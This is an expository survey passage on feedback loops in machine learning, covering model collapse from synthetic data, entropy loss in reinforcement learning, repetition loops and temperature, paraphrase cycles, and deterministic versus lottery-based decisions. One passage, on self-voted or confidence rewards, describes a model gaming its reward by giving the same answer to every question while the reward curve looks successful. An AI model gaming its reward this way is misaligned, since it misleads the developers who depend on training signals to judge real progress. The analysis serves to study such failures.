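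The average error can also hide what happens in a typical run. In another example, the mean of the data is known and each model estimates only the variance. If every generation uses the same number of samples, the average squared error of this estimate grows without limit, yet the variance shrinks towards zero with probability 1. This happens because a few runs with enormous variances dominate the average. In a typical run with 100 samples per generation, the variance halves about every 69 generations.

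Growing batches soon require a lot of computation. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, propose selecting samples with a separate network trained on examples labelled good or bad. The selected samples should move each new estimate back towards the truth. They present this as a solution for batches of constant size, but their main theorem assumes that the noise in each step shrinks to zero. The batches would therefore still have to grow, even if slowly.

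### What real data does

Fresh real data can stop drift from removing all variety. In Gilestro's model, each generation adds m real samples to the n synthetic ones. When m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at about

D = D(real) · 2m / (2m + 1)

Mixing one real sample into each generation's training data preserves two thirds of the original diversity, and mixing in ten preserves 95%. The size of the synthetic batch doesn't affect these fractions, because a larger batch dilutes the real samples but also drifts more slowly.

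That 95% mostly reflects common options. An option with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has a 0.1% chance of appearing among ten real samples. With 10,000 real samples, the chance rises to 63%, but the option can still disappear in the next round of sampling. The real data also has to cover the right subject. When Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics, using all the real data on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading the same amount over all ten preserved 7%.

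The rule that only the number of real samples matters assumes that the model copies its data without bias. At other temperatures, the share of real data matters too. Suppose the true split is 60:40, developers sample synthetic data at T = 0.8, and a fraction r of the training data is real. With large batches, the leader's share x settles where

x = 0.6r + (1 − r) · x^1.25 / (x^1.25 + (1 − x)^1.25)

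With 10% real data, the split ends at about 92:8. With 20% it ends at 80:20, and with 50% at 63:37. Larger batches don't improve these results, because the error comes from the temperature.

Experiments with trained models also support adding real data. About 10% real data was enough to preserve all thirty kinds of image in Gilestro's generator, compared with 5% to preserve most of the diversity in the exact model. Srivastava added 10% real text to GPT-2's training data and excluded the least likely tokens when sampling. Perplexity rose to 1.6 times its starting value, the smallest increase of the four methods compared. But this method also used more training steps, so the real text may not explain the whole difference.

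Keeping old data also helps. Suppose a dataset begins with 100 real samples, each generation adds 100 more drawn from the model at T = 1, and developers train on all of it. Each new batch is a smaller share of the dataset than the last, and by the urn calculation D falls by less than 1% in total, however many generations follow.

The benefit depends on how much earlier data developers keep. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that training on output from the last few models delays total collapse but doesn't prevent it. If developers keep everything but train each model on only a fixed number of samples from the collection, quality declines slowly, according to work summarised in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026). *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concludes that a model can learn entirely from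 another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model learns only from stable sources.

### How severe is model collapse in practice?

Researchers call the decline of models trained on model output "model collapse". Shumailov and colleagues brought it to wide attention with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They distinguish an early stage, in which a model loses rare material, from a late stage, in which its output barely resembles the original data.

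*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, often visible within a few generations, and generally irreversible. Xie and Hu also warn that low sampling temperatures remove rare material from the next training set.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic experiments. Many early studies deleted all existing data after each generation and trained the next model only on the newest output. In reality, old text stays available and new synthetic text is added to it. Several studies found that when data accumulate this way, the error on real data stops growing.

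Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one image experiment, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased, but another group disagreed because it hadn't grown without limit.

Shumailov and colleagues' test on a 125-million-parameter language model is also open to interpretation. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity on real text first rose, then settled 12.5% to 50% above its starting value. Later generations also produced text that the original model would never have written, which Shumailov and colleagues counted as collapse. In the same line of work, models degraded only slightly when 10% of the original data was kept.

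Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate how long total collapse would take in the resampling model. The time grows in proportion to the number of samples, and with around a quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing it begin. (They also multiply the time by the starting entropy, which overstates it when there are many options. In this model, the descendants of a single sample take over after about 2n generations on average, however many options there were.)

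But rare material doesn't last nearly that long. An item that occurs once in the data has a 37% chance of missing the next batch, whether the batch contains 100 samples, as in the earlier example, or a quadrillion. Schaeffer and colleagues expect future models to lose some rare material, though they don't know how much, and they consider a catastrophic loss of overall quality unlikely. Their position is the more convincing one for models trained on mixed web data. The stronger warnings apply to closed loops, in which developers throw away the old data and add nothing new.

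### Why random updates lower entropy

Drift can also affect a model that learns through many small updates. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which every sampled answer gets a reward of 1, regardless of its content. The average effect on entropy is zero under the first-order formula given earlier, but they show that entropy can still fall through the smaller, second-order effects.

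Suppose an option with a probability of 0.6 is equally likely to move up or down by 0.1. Entropy is 0.673 before the move and either 0.611 or 0.693 afterwards, which averages 0.652. The expected probability hasn't changed, but the expected entropy has fallen because the entropy curve is concave, meaning it bends downwards.

Giving every answer a reward of −1 instead of 1 doesn't help. Each update points the opposite way, but the updates still average zero and the curve still bends downwards.

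The theorem applies to the model's parameters instead of its probabilities. It requires that:

- the updates average zero, given everything that has happened so far
- entropy is concave along every update the model might make from its current position

Expected entropy then can't rise, and it falls if the curvature is strict and the updates vary. The guaranteed fall is proportional to η²/m, where η is the learning rate and m is the number of samples per update. Halving the learning rate cuts the guaranteed fall to a quarter, and doubling the samples per update halves it.

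The second condition is restrictive, because for a softmax over two options, entropy is concave in the gap between their scores only while the more likely option has a probability below about 82%. Above that, a single update can raise expected entropy slightly, whether the reward is positive or negative. Over a long run, this two-option policy still tends towards certainty. Its steps shrink as it becomes more certain, so it spends more and more time nearly certain of one option or the other.

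In the language model that Park and colleagues measured, the top token had a probability above 82% at most positions. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a steady fall in a real model, so the experiment matters more.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own answers to school maths problems, once with a reward of 1 for every answer and once with −1. Entropy trended downwards in both cases. When every answer was penalised, most individual updates raised entropy a little because they made common answers less likely. Occasionally the model sampled a rare answer, and penalising it lowered entropy sharply. The published runs used one random seed, so they show that the effect can occur but not how large it usually is.

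The loop needs both random updates and a moving target. If a model learns from samples of a frozen copy of itself, the updates are still random, but the target stays fixed and keeps pulling the model back toward it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, this effect occurs in addition to the tendency of rewards to favour likely tokens. Huang and colleagues found that entropy fell less when they compared each reward with a baseline, which makes the updates less noisy. They take this as evidence that noise contributes to entropy collapse, though the result doesn't show how much of the collapse is due to noise.

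### A penalty that protects correct alternatives

A common way to limit the loss of variety is a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference version, usually the one before training. But the penalty also discourages improvement. In the earlier quadratic example, if training raises accuracy from 80% to 99% and keeps the three-to-one ratio between the correct methods, the KL divergence from the starting model is still 0.18.

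Huang and colleagues propose a conditional KL penalty, which compares the two models only on their correct answers. In this example, the penalty is zero as long as the ratio of factoring to the formula stays at three to one. If factoring grows to 90% and the formula shrinks to 9%, the conditional divergence is 0.08.

For each correct answer i in a group, the method calculates

d(i) = log(probability now / probability in the reference model)

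and subtracts the average of d over all correct answers in the group. It then takes this difference, multiplied by a strength β, away from the answer's reward. Wrong answers get no penalty.

Suppose the model has reached 90% factoring and 9% formula, and a group contains four correct answers by factoring and one by the formula. Factoring has d = 0.41 and the formula has d = −0.80, so the average is 0.16. Each factoring answer loses 0.24β, and the formula answer gains 0.96β. If all the correct answers use factoring, every d equals the average and the penalty has no effect. The penalty can therefore support a method only while the model still samples it.

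Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on maths problems. A strong ordinary KL penalty limited accuracy, while the conditional penalty allowed higher rewards and preserved more variety among correct answers. Over 20 passes through the data, a conditional penalty of strength 1 preserved that variety about as well as an ordinary penalty of strength 0.3, with consistently higher accuracy. The model trained without a penalty did well on problems similar to its training data but collapsed on a much harder test. On that test, the conditional penalty also gave a higher pass@k than an ordinary penalty of similar strength.

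### When a model's own votes decide the reward

The loop tightens if the model also supplies its own reward. For example, one way to train without known solutions is to sample several answers to each question and reward those that match the most common one.

Training a model on the majority vote among its own samples strengthens whichever answer is already most common. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. With 15 samples, the wrong answer wins the vote 79% of the time, and training then makes it more likely. Once the model gives the wrong answer 70% of the time, that answer wins 95% of votes, and at 80% it wins more than 99%. If the correct answer starts ahead, the same process makes the model more accurate.

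Taking more samples doesn't help the correct answer here, because the model gives it less often than the wrong one. With 101 samples, the wrong answer wins the first vote about 98% of the time. Larger batches slow drift, but in a majority vote they also make the correct answer less likely to win by chance.

A higher sampling temperature delays the wrong answer's takeover, but the wrong answer remains more likely than the correct one. At T = 2, the 60:40 split becomes 55:45, and the wrong answer wins a majority vote among 15 samples about two thirds of the time. The correct answer wins by chance more often, but training still favours the wrong one on average.

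Developers could instead reward the model's confidence, for example by using the log probability of each answer as its reward. The average reward is then

Σ π(a) log π(a) = −H

so the training objective is an entropy bonus with its sign reversed. The model can reach the maximum by becoming certain of any answer, right or wrong.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its samples, or for being confident, also allows it to give the same answer to every question. A model that answers "0" every time agrees with itself completely and is fully confident, so it gets the maximum reward without solving any problems. The reward curve would suggest that training had worked, and developers would need questions with known answers to notice the failure.

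## Does a higher temperature get a language model out of a loop?

A language model can also get stuck in a loop while its parameters stay fixed. It writes one token at a time, and its input for each token includes everything it has written so far. Once it has repeated a sentence, it may become more likely to repeat it again, and it can continue until it reaches its length limit. Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in 2020 with *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which showed that sampling at low temperatures can produce generic, repetitive text. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) note in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that most providers of reasoning models now recommend a fairly high temperature to avoid loops.

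### The odds of leaving

Suppose a model is repeating itself, and at the next step the repeated token has a probability of 99% and the only alternative has 1%. As before, a temperature of T turns these 99-to-1 odds into 99^(1/T) to 1.

| Temperature | Odds of repeating | Chance of leaving per step | Average steps to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,801 to 1 | 0.01% | about 9,800 |
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 1% | 100 |
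| 1.5 | 21 to 1 | 4.5% | 22 |
| 2 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 11 |

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gives the formula for any number of alternatives. If Δ(y) is the gap between the score of the repeated token and that of alternative y, the chance of leaving is

S / (1 + S), where S = Σ exp(−Δ(y)/T)

The gap in the example is log 99, or 4.6. If the same 1% were spread evenly over 1,000 alternatives, the chance of leaving the loop would still be 1% at T = 1 but would rise to 32% at T = 1.5. Many of those exits might lead to nonsense.

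Many services combine temperature with top-p sampling, a method from the same paper by Holtzman and colleagues. With p = 0.9, the model samples only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. In the example with one alternative, the repeated token alone exceeds 90% until the temperature reaches about 2.1. If the program applies the temperature first, as is usual, the model can't leave the loop below that temperature, whereas plain temperature sampling leaves some chance of escape at every step.

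### Growing confidence in the repeated text

The 99 to 1 odds change as the model repeats itself. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes how repetition becomes more likely as the number of past repetitions grows, with a larger increase for sentences that were likely to begin with.

Suppose the odds of staying in the loop at T = 1 double with every repetition, and the model has one chance to leave each time. If the chance of leaving starts at 1%, it falls to 0.5%, then to 0.25%. Over an endless text, the chance of ever leaving is only 2%. At T = 1.5 it is 12%, and at T = 0.5 it is 0.01%. A higher temperature still helps, but mostly in the first few repetitions.

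Farid works out what happens when the gap Δ grows at different rates:

- If Δ grows by a fixed amount per repetition, as in this example, the model may never leave, whatever the temperature.
- If Δ grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of repetitions, with a factor of γ, the model is certain to leave when T is at least γ. Below that, it may stay for ever.
- If Δ levels off, the model is certain to leave eventually, but the average wait grows as exp(Δ/T).

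The threshold is at T = γ for the same reason that 1/t and 1/t² give different results in the bandit examples. After c repetitions, the chance of leaving the loop is roughly proportional to c^(−γ/T), and these chances add up to infinity only if T is at least γ.

In the loops that Farid measured in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small, older models, the gap grew and then levelled off. The temperature needed to escape therefore depends on how long the model keeps writing. With one exit per repetition, the model has an even chance of leaving within N repetitions when

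T ≈ Δ / log(N / log 2)

If the gap levels off at 7 (odds of about 1,100 to 1), this temperature is 2.2 for 16 repetitions and 1.2 for 256.

Leaving a loop is only useful if the text afterwards makes sense. These small models produced coherent text only in a narrow range of temperatures, and for some prompts there was no such range. Farid tried raising the temperature when a loop began, rolling the text back to where the loop started, and adjusting the temperature continuously. All three removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid's explanation is that the text already written keeps the model in the loop, while these methods change the randomness of the next choice.

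### Which reasoning models loop?

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. They used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if any run of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

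The table gives the results at temperature zero, or greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely token.

| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

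The exact rates depend on the definition of a loop. If ten appearances of a 10-gram were enough to count as one, QwQ-32B's rate would be 49%, but nearly all the extra cases that the researchers inspected were harmless, such as a formula that the solution needed several times.

Looping fell in every model as the temperature rose, and larger models in the same family looped less. Farid found that larger models need a higher temperature to leave the same kind of loop, so they may enter loops less often but leave them less easily. But the two studies used very different models.

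The most informative comparison is between QwQ-32B and the OpenThinker3 models, which were distilled from it by learning to imitate its written reasoning. A model that imitated QwQ-32B perfectly would loop just as rarely, but the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 30% of its responses, against 4% for QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops. The smaller model also looped more often on harder problems, with loops on 51% of the hardest and 13% of the easiest.

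Unlike the other models, the Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often reached the answer and then got stuck repeating that they were about to present it.

### Hard steps and easy retreats

Pipis and colleagues identify two ways learning errors produce loops. In one, which they call risk aversion, the next useful step is hard for the model to identify, so it may instead take an easy step that makes no progress, such as restating the problem.

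They show this with a proposition. Suppose there are n equally common situations, each with its own correct step. The training examples take the correct step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, the same in all situations, with probability p. Across all examples, the easy step then has frequency p and each of the n correct steps has frequency (1 − p)/n. If a model can't tell the situations apart, the best it can do is match these frequencies.

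With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy step has probability 0.30 and each of the five hard steps has probability 0.14. Although 70% of the examples make progress by taking a hard step, greedy decoding always picks the easy step because it is the most likely single step. If that step leads back to an earlier point, the model loops.

The model takes the easy step 90% of the time at T = 0.2 and 30% of the time at T = 1. At every temperature, the correct step gets only a fifth of the probability that goes to the five hard steps. A higher temperature therefore makes the model try hard steps more often, but doesn't make it any better at choosing among them.

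In an artificial task designed to test this, a small model had to find its way through a network with five paths leading out from a central point, only one of which reached the goal. Its training examples were random walks that returned to the start 30% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the model kept going back and forth between the start and the centre and reached the goal only 5% of the time, whereas picking a path at random would succeed 20% of the time.

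When the training examples also included some wrong paths followed by a return to the start, the model learned to try different paths. At a temperature of 1, it reached the goal 72% of the time, but its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a model that had learned the task perfectly.

A loop in a real model shows the same pattern. OpenThinker3-1.5B was solving a problem about pairing letters into two-letter words and got stuck restating that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text off where the final loop began and had both student and teacher continue from there 50 times. At T = 0.7, one of the student's continuations contained a key insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At T = 1, the figures were 8 and 32. The higher temperature helped the student, but far less than better learning would have. (GPT-5 judged the continuations, and this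 was a single problem.)

### Making the same mistake again

The other cause of loops is that a model's errors can persist. In another version of the task, the training walks took each of the five paths equally often and returned to the start after a wrong one. The model's learned probabilities differed from the correct 20% by only around five percentage points. But the path it gave the highest probability on one visit to the centre usually had the highest probability on the next visit too.

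Greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, so a small preference becomes a fixed choice. With greedy decoding, the model took its most-visited path about 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of cases. At the positive temperatures tested, it reached the goal about 99% of the time, and at T = 1 its walks were about as long as those of a perfect learner.

Part of the model's preference for a path must come from what it learned in training, rather than from having just taken that path. Even its second choice stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding never selects a second choice.

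Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because it reduces loops without correcting the errors that cause them. It works well when the errors are small, as they are here, but leaves the model slow and less accurate when they are large. Changing the training examples can work better. When the walks in those examples were slightly biased toward untried paths, the model stopped looping and reached 100% accuracy under greedy decoding, which uses no randomness.

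Training examples can also explain why confidence grows as a loop continues. When the researchers made one in every thousand training walks do nothing but loop, the model's probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as it repeated itself.

An ideal predictor would do this. An ordinary walk returns from the centre with probability 0.3, while a looping one always does, so each return multiplies the odds that the walk is a looping one by 1/0.3. The probability that it is a looping walk starts at 0.1%, passes 50% after six returns and exceeds 99% after ten. Ordinary web text also contains some passages that repeat many times, so a language model could learn from it that the more often a passage has repeated, the more likely it is to repeat again.

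*Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar limit to what raising the temperature can do, in a test designed to provoke loops. Higher temperatures made repetition less frequent, but loops in numerical problems persisted at T = 1, and raising the temperature often made the reasoning less accurate.

### Loops across separate requests

A loop can also form when a model's output becomes the input of a new request. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase sentences from books, film scripts and news 50 times in a row. Each request contained only the instruction and the latest version of the sentence, so the model had no access to earlier versions.

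Under greedy decoding, the same input gives practically the same output, so a chain starts to cycle once a text repeats exactly. Most chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, changed "begin" to "start" in one short sentence, then back to "begin", and kept alternating.

Sampling at T = 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9 delayed this considerably. GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences in 50 steps, depending on the source of the text. In runs extended to 500 steps, it produced an average of 104 to 163. In the last 50 of those steps, 66% to 76% of the chains were still producing new sentences, while 5% to 11% had narrowed to three or fewer sentences.

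These counts treat any change of wording as a new sentence, so they can miss a cycle in which the wording varies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found such cycles in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* by measuring similarity instead. They had models paraphrase texts 15 times and compared each version with the one two steps earlier, using a score that is 1 for identical texts and falls as more characters differ. The score was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, whereas a text and its direct paraphrase would score about 0.32.

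The models were alternating between two groups of similar wordings. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because paraphrasing is reversible, so the earlier version is a good paraphrase of the current one. They found similar cycles when models translated text back and forth and when they polished it. When they asked for a version that differed from the last two, the cycle grew to three steps.

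Raising the temperature above the default of 0.6 made the versions differ more, but the two-step cycle remained. At still higher temperatures, the models wrote nonsense. The cycle also remained when the text was passed between four models. Swapping words in 5% of the text after each step weakened the cycle more, lowering the score from 0.77 to 0.62. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only to 0.73.

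The main experiments limited the effect of randomness, because the researchers generated ten candidates at each step and kept the most probable one. When they picked a candidate at random instead, the cycle weakened with little loss of meaning. So the way a system selects among its samples can cancel much of the randomness that produced them.

### Models in conversation

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studies a looser kind of loop. Three copies of a model talked to one another without a set topic, usually for 200 rounds. The researchers converted each stretch of ten rounds into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far the conversation had moved from its first ten rounds. They also compared separate conversations.

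They tested temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2. The table compares the two extremes.

| Measure | Phi-4 | GPT-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in vocabulary from T = 0 to T = 2 | about 36-fold | about 21-fold |
| Distance from the start, T = 0 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Distance from the start, T = 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Distance between conversations, T = 0 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Distance between conversations, T = 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

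At the highest temperature, T = 2, the models used far more words but covered a narrower range of meaning. This is probably because much of the text was close to random, and a program that measures meaning rates stretches of random text as similar to one another. Diversity of meaning rose and fell between the lowest and highest temperatures, but no temperature reliably raised it above its level at the default of 0.9.

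Kong and colleagues also tried 12 other kinds of change, including different prompts, mixed groups of models and more participants. None reliably widened the range of coherent conversation. Training a model to be more diverse pushed separate conversations apart, but only because each got stuck repeating different nonsense. A conversation's distance from its start also levelled off when a single model continued from its own output, so the effect doesn't depend on models agreeing with one another.

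The term "collapse" may overstate the result. A conversation that moved among many topics, all about equally far from its opening, would also level off on this measure. A separate measure of variety within each stretch fell by only 0.02 over time. The comparison with people is stronger, because Reddit discussions about the same topics scored 0.31 higher on the variety measure.

### Options the model barely represents

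A higher temperature can make a neglected option more likely, but it does the same for every other unlikely token, and a vocabulary contains far more wrong tokens than right ones.

Suppose ten tokens would be good continuations. The model divides 99.8% of its probability evenly among nine of them and gives the tenth 0.1%. It spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over 100,000 unsuitable tokens.

| Temperature | Nine common good tokens | Neglected good token | All unsuitable tokens |
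|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 1.25 | 97.3% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 81.4% | 0.39% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.24% | 76.7% |

As the temperature rises, the neglected token becomes more likely up to a point, then less likely as the unsuitable tokens take up more of the probability. Errors also accumulate over a text. If every position had these probabilities, a run of 20 tokens would contain no unsuitable ones 98% of the time at T = 1, 60% at T = 1.25 and 2% at T = 1.5.

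In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) analyse the effect of temperature on precision, the share of the model's output that is plausible, and recall, the share of plausible texts that the model covers. They show that when few tokens are acceptable and the model is already fairly accurate, recall must eventually fall as temperature rises. To check the assumption that few tokens are acceptable, they used a strong model to estimate how many are plausible at each position. Less than 0.1% of the vocabulary accounted for 90% of the probability for programming problems, and about 4% did for stories.

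In their experiments, lowering the temperature usually improved precision. On programming and story-writing tasks, raising it improved recall little or not at all before recall began to fall.

Verine and colleagues therefore changed the training objective. One of their methods multiplies each token's training signal by q^(1−α), where q is the probability the model currently gives it. With α = 1.4, a token at 1% counts almost five times as much as a token at 50%, so training gives more weight to tokens the model tends to leave out. A developer can then lower the temperature to recover some precision.

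Another of their methods raised recall in story writing from 8.9% to 12.6% for Olmo-1B, with precision almost unchanged at 81%. For a larger model, it raised recall from 4.4% to 26.9%, but precision fell from 83% to 57%. Training was also less stable with the new objectives than with the usual one.

A model's answers can also be too varied already, which makes a higher temperature the wrong remedy. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures this by taking the probability that two independent model answers to the same question agree and dividing it by the same probability for people. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied.

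Adjusting the temperature could bring this ratio to 1 and still leave the answers wrong. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a survey question, while the model says yes 10% of the time. Two people agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two of the model's answers agree with probability 0.82. At T = 5.4, the model says yes 40% of the time, so the ratio is 1, but the model still mostly answers no while most people answer yes. No temperature can raise yes above 50%, because temperature doesn't change which answer is more likely.

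Skobelev and colleagues instead trained four small models on real people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming tasks, two models started out too varied and two too uniform, and training on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level.

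Too few examples could make the problem worse. The model that started closest to the human level rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey early in training, before more data brought it back down.

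## What does randomness cost in predictability, and what does it buy?

Random choice makes it harder to predict a system's next choice from its current state, but it can make it easier to predict, before the loop starts, where the loop will end.

### Foreseeing the next draw and foreseeing the outcome

The urn with squared weights shows both effects. Suppose it starts with equal numbers of red and black balls, and the player picks a colour by coin toss with probability e.

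| Probability of a coin toss (e) | Correct guesses of the next draw, late in the run | Red's long-run share, as seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% or nearly 100%, equally likely |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% or 95%, equally likely |
| 0.4 | 72% | 28% or 72%, equally likely |
| 0.5 or more | 50% | 50% |

Without coin tosses, an observer late in the run can predict almost every draw, but nobody could have known at the start which colour would dominate. Adding enough coin tosses moves every run toward an even split but makes the next draw unpredictable.

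Bandit learners behave similarly. A greedy learner's choices are predictable once it has settled on an option, but nobody can know at the start which option that will be. An epsilon-greedy learner with a constant ε ends up favouring the better option in every run, but it keeps making occasional random picks.

Some kinds of randomness make both forecasts harder. In the plain Pólya urn, the draws make the final share unpredictable because each one changes the odds of later draws. Coin tosses don't depend on what the urn contains, so their chance effects don't build up in this way.

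### The same songs in eight separate markets

A real market runs only once, so nobody can see how else it might have turned out. To get around this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built several copies of one market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Visitors chose songs to listen to, rated them and could then download them.

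The site assigned each visitor at random to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site split this second group at random into eight "worlds". Every world started with zero downloads, and its visitors saw only that world's counts.

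In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and visitors in the social influence condition saw the most downloaded songs at the top.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success in each world by its share of all downloads there. They measured its unpredictability as the average difference in that share between every pair of worlds. If a song got 1%, 3% and 8% of downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 2, 5 and 7 points, which average 4.7. For comparison, they repeatedly split the independent group in two at random and compared the halves.

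In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and it was less predictable. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. The songs that did best in the independent group never did very badly in the eight worlds, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

These differences arose among similar groups of people choosing from the same songs, so nobody could have predicted them by knowing more about the songs or the audience. Salganik and colleagues suggest that this is why experts so often fail to predict hits. Ormerod and Glass (2009), in *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, also describe outcomes as inherently hard to predict in advance when people's decisions directly influence one another.

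The more people know about each other's choices, the more they seem to agree, so someone who saw only one world might conclude that its top song was bound to win because it was the best.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, inverted the song popularity shown to visitors. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

The eight worlds had no designed brake, although listeners' own tastes limited how far the loop could go. Inequality and unpredictability were lower in the experiment that showed songs in random order, which suggests that a brake might reduce both. But the layout also changed from a grid to a column between the two experiments, so the order may not explain the whole difference.

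### The case for deterministic decisions

A deterministic system always makes the same decision from the same data, so engineers can rerun a faulty decision and trace what went wrong. They can do the same with a program that makes random choices if it stores its seed, the number the computer uses to generate its "random" draws. But somebody has to protect the seed, or an official could repeat a lottery until a favoured applicant wins.

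Deterministic systems are also simpler to audit. To check a deterministic loan model for discrimination, an auditor can change only the applicant's sex and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a randomised model approves one version of the application 50% of the time and the other 45%. An auditor who sees only the decisions needs about 1,600 per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the model reports its probabilities, comparing the two once is enough.

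Deterministic rules also treat like cases alike. If two identical applicants each have an independent 50% chance of approval, they get different answers half the time. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) list greater consistency as one achievable benefit of replacing human judgement with algorithms. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when outcomes depend directly on a single ranking.

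A system that doesn't explore always gives people the option it estimates to be best. Hedden and Raghavan point out that nobody wants to buy a car that is probably second-best just to gather information for future customers.

### The case for lotteries

A hospital with one kidney cannot treat two patients with equal needs alike. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness often requires a lottery in such situations. They build on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is a fairness-based reason, such as need or merit, for a person to receive something. A person who loses out still had a claim, and a chance of winning is the next best thing to satisfying it.

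Broome extends this to unequal claims. Suppose one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with the kidney and the other has a 49% chance. A rule that always picks the higher number gives the second patient no chance of receiving the kidney, although their claim is almost as strong. In a weighted lottery, each person's chance of receiving it is proportional to the strength of their claim, so here the chances would be 51% and 49%.

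The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. If two patients had survival chances of 99% and 1%, the second would still win once in a hundred draws. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places directly to people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among those near the cut-off.

Their second argument is that nobody knows exactly how strong each claim is. In a census dataset often used to test income predictions, 95% of people share their recorded characteristics with both someone who has a high income and someone who has a low one. Models with the same overall accuracy can also disagree about individuals. A deterministic system may therefore be consistent and still depend on an arbitrary choice of model.

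The harm grows when the same people keep losing. If many employers buy the same screening software, one mistake can shut an applicant out of all of them, which Jain and colleagues call systemic exclusion. Early decisions can also affect later ones. For example, a hospital may give scarce treatment to patients with a longer life expectancy, which depends partly on the care they received before. A lottery weakens this self-reinforcing loop by giving some treatment to people whom earlier decisions disadvantaged.

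Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their recommendation of lotteries, because defendants don't compete for a limited number of acquittals and each case has to be judged separately. They also reject ordinary human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery, since human biases can concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

### What lotteries cost in accuracy

A full weighted lottery can make selections much worse. Suppose an employer has interview places for a quarter of its applicants, whose chances of proving suitable average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the employer picks the top quarter, those selected have an average chance of about 69%. If it runs a weighted lottery among all applicants, the average is only about 54%.

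The loss is much smaller with a partial lottery. With 1,000 applicants and 250 places, the employer could give 125 places to the top 125 applicants and draw the other 125 at random from the next 250. The average chance of the people selected then falls by less than two percentage points.

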